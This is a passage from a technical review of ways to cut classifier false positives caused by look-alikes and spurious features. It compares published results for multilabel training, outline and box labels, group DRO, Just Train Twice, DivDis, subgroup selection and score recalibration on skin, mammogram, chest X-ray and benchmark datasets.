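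Worst-group accuracy doesn't show which kind of error changed, and the paper doesn't identify the worst group in Waterbirds. For a detector of water birds, the improvement would mean fewer false positives if that group was land birds on water, or fewer missed birds if it was water birds on land.

### Skin diseases in 757 classes

Dermatology suits finer labels because doctors have names for thousands of skin conditions, and many harmless ones look like cancer. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) used 129,450 images of 2,032 diseases. Dermatologists had arranged the diseases in a tree by appearance and treatment. An algorithm then split the tree into 757 training classes, small enough to be specific but large enough to learn from. To get the probability of a broader category, such as malignant lesions, the team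 added up the probabilities of the classes within it.

They compared this network with one trained directly on the broad classes. *Skin Lesion Analyser* (2019) lists both sets of results:

| Accuracy | Trained on broad classes | Trained on 757 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Three broad classes | 69.4% | 72.1% |
| Nine broad classes | 48.9% | 55.4% |

The three broad classes are benign growths, malignant growths and conditions that aren't growths. The gain was larger with nine classes than with three, the opposite of the trend the Carnegie Mellon team found in CIFAR-100. Skin diseases in different treatment groups can look very similar, so the nine-class task may have depended more on fine distinctions.

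This is good evidence that finer classes improved accuracy on this dataset, since the gains exceed the standard deviations of 0.9 and 1.7 points across nine rounds of cross-validation, but it doesn't show whether they reduced false positives. Esteva and colleagues measured sensitivity and specificity on cancers and harmless look-alikes, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy, but only for the network trained on 757 classes. Other researchers couldn't make the missing comparison with coarser training because the team had not released its data, as *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* points out.

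### Dividing up the rare conditions

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, come closer to testing labels for look-alikes. A classifier trained to identify 26 common skin conditions can misclassify a rarer condition as one of them. The team wanted the network to detect such cases so that it could refer them to a doctor.

One version of the network had 26 classes for the common conditions and one extra class for all the rare ones. Another replaced that extra class with 68, one for each rare condition in the training set. The test set contained 65 rare conditions that neither version had seen in training. This makes the test hard but realistic, because nobody can label every look-alike in advance.

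| | AUROC, rare against common | FPR at 95% recall | Accuracy on common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class for rare conditions | 0.756 ± 0.009 | 72.3% ± 1.7 | 72.8% ± 0.3 |
| 68 classes | 0.783 ± 0.004 | 72.9% ± 0.3 | 75.6% ± 0.3 |
| 68 classes and a coarse loss | 0.794 ± 0.010 | 65.9% ± 1.1 | 74.0% ± 0.6 |

The figures are averages over five runs. Dividing the rare conditions raised AUROC by 2.7 points, clearly more than the variation between runs, but the false positive rate didn't fall. AUROC can improve while performance at a particular threshold stays the same. The same could be true of any study that reports only AUROC. (Roy and colleagues don't specify which group counts as positive, so a false positive could be a common condition flagged as rare or a rare one accepted as common.)

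The false positive rate fell only when the team added a loss for the coarse question of whether a condition was rare or common:

total loss = fine loss + λ × coarse loss

The best results came with λ = 0.1. Because the fine loss already contains the coarse loss, this objective is close to the adjustable one that Pirovano and colleagues later proposed. Apart from overall scale, setting λ to 0.1 is the same as multiplying the intra-class loss by 1/1.1, or 0.91. With λ = 0.5 the false positive rate rose to 76.3%, and with λ = 1 it rose to 80.7% while accuracy on common conditions fell to 50.5%. Roy and colleagues suggest that a strong coarse loss smooths out the differences between classes too much.

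Using 68 classes with the coarse loss also reduced false positives by 3 to 9 points in three other pretrained networks, though accuracy on common conditions fell by 2 to 5 points in each. The team didn't add the coarse loss to the version with a single rare class, so the finer labels may not have been necessary for the reduction.

They also varied the number of rare conditions in training. AUROC rose from 0.731 with 17 conditions to 0.794 with 68. But the number of rare cases also grew, from 230 to 1,111, so the network may have benefited from seeing more look-alikes.

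### Mammograms and the camera angle

Tardy and Mateus (2022), in *Leveraging Multi-Task Learning to Cope With Poor and Missing Labels of Mammograms*, compared several extra tasks on the same images. The main task was to classify a mammogram as benign or malignant, with 2,016 images for training and 504 for testing. The extra tasks were to reconstruct the image and to predict breast density, the camera angle and a radiologist's rating of the probability of cancer.

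The comparison overstates the benefit of the extra tasks because the multi-task network had feature fusion, which passes features from every level of the network to the outputs, and the single-task network did not. The single-task network had an AUROC of 0.707. With feature fusion, a network trained only on cancer reached 0.751, which is the fairer baseline.

| Task added | AUROC | Change from 0.751 |
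|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.781 | +0.030 |
| Radiologist's cancer rating | 0.776 | +0.025 |
| Camera angle | 0.764 | +0.013 |
| Breast density | 0.745 | −0.006 |
| All four | 0.805 | +0.054 |

The radiologist's rating is almost another version of the target, and one of its six categories is confirmed cancer. Yet reconstruction, which needs no medical labels, helped about as much. The camera angle, which has no bearing on whether a lump is malignant, also seems to have helped a little. (The paper's text swaps the figures for camera angle and density, so the density labels may have helped instead.) None of these tasks involves naming a benign finding that resembles cancer. Together with Kulkarni and colleagues' results, this suggests that at least part of the benefit of extra labels comes from simply having a second task.

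The differences between tasks are uncertain, however. Each score is an average over the ten epochs (passes through the training data) with the best test-set results, so the scores are probably too high, and the reported standard deviations don't measure variation between runs.

Tardy and Mateus also compared false positives at equal recall, on 410 mammograms from a public dataset that they hadn't used for training. With thresholds that caught 95% of the cancers, the false positive rate was 94% for the single-task network and 71% for the network with all four extra tasks. The single-task network again lacked feature fusion, which may explain part of the reduction, and 71% is still far too high for clinical use.

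The comparisons differ widely in what they added and how well they controlled for other changes:

| Domain and study | Added in training | Control | Change in false positives or worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments (Vaidya and colleagues) | Nine identities | Toxicity-only networks; no control for triple weight on look-alikes | BPSN AUC up about 5–7% for four groups |
| Comments (Kumar and Kumar) | Five toxicity subtypes | Same networks, toxicity only; no repeat runs | BPSN AUC up for six of nine groups |
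| Comments, small CivilComments (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Reconstruction and penalty | Same network, five seeds | Worst group 67.4% to 69.4% |
| Sentence pairs, MultiNLI (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Reconstruction and penalty | Baseline from another paper | Worst group 67.6% to 69.7% |
| Bird photographs, Waterbirds (Kulkarni and colleagues) | Reconstruction and penalty | Same network, five seeds | Worst group 85.4% to 87.5% |
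| Skin diseases (Esteva and colleagues) | 757 disease classes | Training on three or nine broad classes | Not reported |
| Rare skin conditions (Roy and colleagues) | 68 classes for rare conditions | One class for all of them, five runs | FPR 72.3% to 72.9%; 65.9% with coarse loss |
| Mammograms (Tardy and Mateus) | Four extra tasks | Single-task network without feature fusion | FPR 94% to 71% at 95% recall |

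## Other remedies for the same false positives

Developers can try to reduce false positives on look-alikes without training a network to predict more labels. They can mark where the target is, penalize errors on look-alikes more heavily during training, train competing predictors and pick one, or correct the scores afterwards. Some of these methods need the same look-alike labels as multilabel training but use them differently, while others need none.

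### Marking where the target is

When an X-ray has only the label "pneumothorax", a network has no way to determine whether the label refers to the air or to the chest drain. Outlining the air removes this ambiguity. Saab, Hooper and colleagues tested this in *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (2022), using 12,047 chest X-rays, 2,669 of them with a pneumothorax. They trained one network on yes-or-no labels and others to mark the pneumothorax, from either expert outlines or boxes.

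Their main measure, robust AUROC, tests how well a model separates X-rays that show a pneumothorax but no drain from those that show a drain but no pneumothorax. The tests of the 124-label model did not include this comparison.

| Labels | Overall AUROC | Robust AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

The yes-or-no network did well overall but ranked the hard cases slightly worse than chance. Outlines raised overall AUROC by only 2 points but raised robust AUROC by 36.

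Some of that gain may come from other differences between the networks. The yes-or-no network had a different design, and the paper mentions random distortions of the training images only for the networks that learned locations. The comparison between boxes and outlines is cleaner because those networks shared a design and a training procedure.

Location labels add no information to a negative image, since "no pneumothorax" already implies that no pixel shows one. They should therefore help most with features that accompany the target, such as drains. A network trained on outlines could still mistake a look-alike, such as a skin fold, for a pneumothorax.

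### The argument for tighter labels

Saab and colleagues model an image as a grid of pixels, each belonging to the abnormality, a spurious feature or the background. A location label marks every pixel within a set distance of the abnormality. The coarsest label marks the whole image, which is equivalent to a yes-or-no label, and the finest marks only the abnormality.

Let γ be the share of marked pixels that are truly abnormal, and w the probability that a pixel outside the abnormality is spurious. Suppose abnormal pixels have an average brightness of μₐ, spurious pixels μₛ and background pixels 0, all with variance σ². The variance among the marked pixels is then

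σ² + γμₐ² + w(1 − γ)μₛ² − [γμₐ + w(1 − γ)μₛ]²

With an exact label, γ is 1 and only σ² remains. The team argues that lower variance makes the network's representations of positives more similar, which earlier theory links to robustness. The formula assumes that the spurious feature never overlaps the abnormality and is equally common in the marked border and the rest of the background.

Their other measure is the mutual information, within the marked area, between whether a pixel is abnormal and whether it is spurious. Mutual information is how much you learn about one fact from knowing another, and it is zero when the two are unrelated.

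For their synthetic images, which are 40 pixels wide with an abnormality 8 pixels wide and a spurious patch 12 pixels wide, the formulas give these values:

| Marked area | Share truly abnormal | Variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 4% | 9.5 | 0.004 |
| Abnormality and a four-pixel border | 25% | 9.0 | 0.021 |
| Abnormality and a one-pixel border | 64% | 6.0 | 0.036 |
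| Abnormality only | 100% | 1.0 | 0 |

The variance falls as the label tightens, but more than half of the fall comes from removing the last pixel of border. Mutual information rises ninefold before it drops to zero. The proof allows a rise, but the paper calls it slight. Under the non-overlap assumption, mutual information also reflects only that no pixel can be both abnormal and spurious, which should help a network rather than mislead it. The variance argument is more convincing, but it doesn't prove that a trained network will ignore the drain.

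### Melanoma and the price of an outline

The non-overlap assumption fails badly for skin cancer. Saab and colleagues used 2,594 skin images with seven misleading features, including hair, gel bubbles and rulers. Their test set reversed the features' correlations with melanoma. Robust AUROC was 0.359 with yes-or-no labels, 0.305 with boxes and 0.727 with outlines.

The boxes covered roughly 50% more of the image than the outlines, so they included more of the misleading features. Even the outline-trained network performed worst with features that tend to lie on the lesion. Hair always overlapped the lesion, and bubbles did in about half the images that had them.

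Outlines also take longer to draw. Saab and colleagues assume one click for a yes-or-no label, two for a box and 45 for an outline, at one second per click and $100 an hour. For 10,000 positives, boxes would add about $280 to the cost of yes-or-no labels, and outlines would add about $12,200. These figures leave out the time a doctor needs to find the abnormality.

A developer may not need that many. With 600 training X-rays, half of them positive, robust AUROC was 0.656 for outlines and 0.654 for boxes, about 20 points above the yes-or-no network. Under the same assumptions, 300 outlines would add about $370 to the cost and 300 boxes about $8. Outlines did noticeably better than boxes only with more data, scoring 0.749 compared with 0.715 for boxes at 2,200 X-rays.

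In the chest-tube study by Rueckel and colleagues, the multi-abnormality model and the public model CheXNet were trained without outlines and reached an AUROC of at most 0.778. An intermediate model trained with outlines for 47% of its positives scored 0.726 on one-sided pneumothoraces, and the final model, with outlines for all its positives, scored 0.877.

The intermediate model's AUROC was 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 for those without. The final model scored 0.892 and 0.831, which narrowed the gap from 17 points to 6. But its training images also came from more hospitals, and a few came from the test hospital. The team had also dropped the positives that software had labelled from written reports. Because of these other changes, the improvement can't be attributed to the outlines alone.

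Rueckel and colleagues argue that outlines could also protect against confounders nobody has noticed. A drain label offers no such protection.

### Training for the worst group

If developers already have labels for the look-alikes, they can use them to change the loss without adding outputs. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, divides the training data into groups and minimises the average loss of the worst one:

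loss = max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

The invented EEG example has 9,500 ordinary negatives and 200 look-alikes. A hypothetical model A has an average loss of 0.05 on the ordinary negatives and 2.3 on the look-alikes, and a hypothetical model B has 0.15 and 0.30. Averaged over all the negatives, the loss is 0.096 for A and 0.153 for B, so ordinary training selects A. Group DRO selects B because the loss on its worst group is 0.30, compared with 2.3 for A.

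In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019), the algorithm gives each group a weight and raises the weights of groups with high losses as training goes on:

new weight of g ∝ old weight of g × exp(step size × loss in g)

The weights sum to one, and each example affects the network in proportion to its group's weight. Every training example needs a group label, but the trained model doesn't need one to classify a new input.

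Group DRO can fail when a network is large enough to memorise its training data, because every group's training loss is then close to zero and there is little left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people were men. Worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. When they stopped training early, it rose to 88.3% with group DRO and fell to 25.0% with ordinary training.

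Sampling every group equally often is simpler than group DRO, and on Waterbirds and CelebA it came within 3 to 6 points of it. On MultiNLI it scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training at 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, wanted similar results without group labels for the training data. Their method, JTT, uses a network's own mistakes to find the difficult examples:

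1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but only briefly, so that it learns the easy patterns and can't memorise the exceptions.
2. List the training examples that it gets wrong.
3. Train a new network on all the data, with each listed example repeated a fixed number of times.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
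| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

Liu and colleagues also report accuracy for each Waterbirds group, from which false positive rates can be calculated. A water bird detector trained in the ordinary way would wrongly flag 26.7% of land birds photographed over water. Based on worst-group accuracy, that rate is at most 13.3% with JTT and 8.6% with group DRO. Both methods also improved accuracy on water birds photographed over land, the hardest water birds to detect, so they did not reduce false positives by missing more of those birds.

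JTT still needs group labels in the validation set, which developers use to choose how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. When Liu and colleagues made these choices using average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, only 119 group-labeled validation images worked as well as the full validation set, but half that number lowered worst-group accuracy to 76.0%.

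The list of mistakes is also imprecise. On Waterbirds it included 87.5% of the worst group, but these examples made up only 19.1% of the list. In data with many wrong labels, much of the list could be mislabelled examples. The Stanford seizure notes would be poorly suited to JTT, because an early network might correctly predict "no seizure" for an example mislabelled "seizure", and the second round of training would then repeat the wrong label many times.

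On the pneumothorax X-rays that Saab and colleagues used, JTT raised robust AUROC only from 0.455 to 0.559. GEORGE, which clusters a network's internal features and uses the clusters as groups for group DRO, reached 0.634. Both scored well below training with boxes or outlines. This is one of the few direct comparisons between different kinds of remedy, but it somewhat disadvantages JTT because it was run as if nobody knew about the drains.

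### Training predictors that disagree

Reweighting can't help if the training data contain no look-alikes, for example if every pneumothorax has a drain and every other X-ray has none.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, address this with a method called DivDis. It trains one network with several outputs, usually two, all of which must classify the labelled training data correctly. The method also needs unlabelled data from the place of use, where the target and the misleading feature sometimes come apart. On those data, the loss penalises mutual information between the outputs' predictions:

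total loss = classification loss + λ₁ × mutual information + λ₂ × penalty for implausible class proportions

Making the outputs' predictions statistically independent encourages them to use different features. Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't do this, because an output that always gave the opposite answer would disagree every time while relying on the same feature. In the X-ray example, one output might rely on the drain and the other on the air. A radiologist would then label a few X-rays on which the two outputs disagree most, and the developer would keep the output that got more of them right.

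Lee and colleagues removed every image with a mismatched bird and background from the Waterbirds training set. Using 16 labels to choose between its outputs, DivDis then reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 36.0% for a pair of independently trained networks with the same selection step. With only four labels, it still did better than two methods that trained on 128 labelled examples from the test conditions.

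Results on the ordinary benchmarks were mixed. On Waterbirds, DivDis scored 85.6%, about the same as JTT, and still reached 81.0% when tuned for average accuracy. On CelebA it scored only 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a well-tuned JTT. DivDis also can't discover a feature that never varies separately from another in the unlabelled data. If every patient at the new hospital who has a pneumothorax also has a drain, and no other patient has one, there are no informative cases on which its outputs can differ.

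### Grouping by the wrong thing

Group DRO requires dividing the data into groups, and the obvious division may be wrong. For example, a hospital that finds its detector less accurate for women than for men might balance the sexes in training. This kind of correction usually made matters worse in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025).

In one of their experiments, the target was pleural effusion and the misleading feature was a pacemaker. The pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other, so a network that relied on it would have different accuracy for each sex. In the test data, the pacemaker was unrelated to the diagnosis. The team trained 306 models on four datasets, changing the groups while keeping the methods the same.

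Grouping by both the target and the misleading feature raised AUROC by more than 0.10 in some cases. Grouping by the attribute that showed the disparity, such as sex, lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments. For the two reweighting methods, group DRO and balanced sampling, the worst groupings lowered AUROC by up to 0.04.

For example, suppose that among 800 training patients, 350 have both an effusion and a pacemaker, 350 have neither, 50 have only an effusion and 50 have only a pacemaker. A patient with a pacemaker then has an 87.5% chance of an effusion. If half the patients are already women, balancing the sexes does not change this. Balancing the four combinations of effusion and pacemaker makes each a quarter of the data, so the chance of an effusion becomes 50% with or without a pacemaker.

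Alloula and colleagues measured how close each grouping could bring the training data to the test data. This closeness correlated with performance (0.73 to 0.97), but calculating it requires knowing the test distribution, which developers rarely do. Getting up to 10% of the group labels wrong did little harm, and splitting good groups more finely made little difference. JTT also depended on the choice of groups because it was tuned using group labels.

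The same mistake is possible with EEG. The binary seizure detector did worst on children, but grouping the recordings by age might not help if the real cause is a kind of spike that is more common in children.

### Labelling a few images and inferring the rest

*SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) aims to use very few group labels, because they are expensive. An expert labels ten images for each combination of diagnosis and misleading feature, or 40 in all when both are yes-or-no. An existing image network converts every image into a list of numbers. The method averages these lists separately for labeled images with and without the feature, then gives each remaining image the label of the closer average. These guesses had an AUROC of 0.973 for medical devices in chest X-rays and 0.809 for rulers in skin images.

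SpurCon then trains a small network to move images with the same diagnosis closer together. It pulls hardest on pairs of images from the same patient that differ only in the misleading feature, such as X-rays taken before and after a doctor inserted a tube. A simple classifier makes the final prediction.

| Worst-group accuracy | Chest X-rays (pneumothorax) | Skin images (melanoma) |
|---|---|---|
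| Simple classifier | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Simple classifier with balanced groups | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| JTT | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| SpurCon | 73.0% | 65.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the inferred labels. Giving the groups equal weight in the simple classifier already produced 35 of the 37 points that SpurCon gained on chest X-rays, and 59 of the 65 it gained on skin images. More complicated methods also did no better than rebalancing alone on chest X-rays in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026).

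JTT may have scored lower partly because Nadir and colleagues ran it on a network pretrained on everyday photographs, while SpurCon used one pretrained on medical images.

The 0.0% for skin images is also misleading. Only 115 of the 6,345 test lesions were malignant, so a model that labeled every lesion benign would have an accuracy of 98.2%. The simple classifier had the same accuracy, so its failure may have had nothing to do with rulers. SpurCon's average accuracy was 80.3%, and the smallest test group had 27 images, so each image changed that group's accuracy by almost 4 percentage points.

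### Correcting the scores after training

A developer can also leave the network alone and adjust its output. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, start from the observation that a network trained on biased data learns a different base rate for each group. In their training data, 75% of X-rays with a drain showed a pneumothorax, but only 25% of those without. They recalibrate each group's scores as if both had the same rate:

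new odds = old odds × (odds at the common rate / odds at the group's own rate)

With a common rate of 50%, a score of 0.75 on an X-ray with a drain and a score of 0.25 on one without both become 0.50, so the drain alone no longer changes the score.

An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.23 on the mismatched cases, which are untreated pneumothoraces and drains without a pneumothorax. Recalibration raised this to 0.73, but it lowered AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases where the presence or absence of a drain matched the diagnosis. Recalibration therefore discards useful evidence whenever drains do predict the disease. It also requires someone to record whether each new patient has a drain. The test sets had only 100 images each.

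This network had learned useful features from coarse labels, like the merged-class network that Yang and colleagues studied. Its scores still contained enough information about the air to separate most cases once the drain's effect was removed.

On a second dataset, recalibration also did better than the location-label method that Saab and colleagues had developed.

### Choosing a remedy

When a look-alike is known and every training example is labelled for it, balanced sampling is a sensible first step because it takes little effort and is easy to check. Group DRO is worth trying next, with early stopping or another strong limit on memorisation. Multilabel training uses the same labels, so a developer can also try it and compare the methods' false positives on the look-alikes at equal recall. Recalibration is another option if staff using the model will know whether the misleading feature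 is present.

When a look-alike is known but unlabelled, it may be enough to label a few dozen examples and infer the remaining labels, if an existing network can recognise the feature. This worked much better for medical devices than for rulers. When the feature sits beside the target, drawing a few hundred boxes may be a better use of an expert's time. Developers can also edit images to create the missing combinations, as Cooke and colleagues did.

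An unknown look-alike is harder to address. Outlines don't require anyone to name it, and DivDis may expose it if there are unlabelled data from where the model will be used. JTT is less suitable than it seems, because it can't be tuned reliably without group labels. It may be better to start with an expert review of the model's mistakes, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest-drain problem.

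No published study appears to have compared multilabel training that names the look-alikes with group DRO, JTT, DivDis or location labels on the same data, and none seems to have directly compared any of these remedies on EEG. Chest X-rays would be the easiest place to start because the dataset Saab and colleagues used already has an outline for every pneumothorax and drain labels for many of the images. One team could train separate models using drain labels, balanced groups and outlines, then count each model's false alarms on drains at the same recall.
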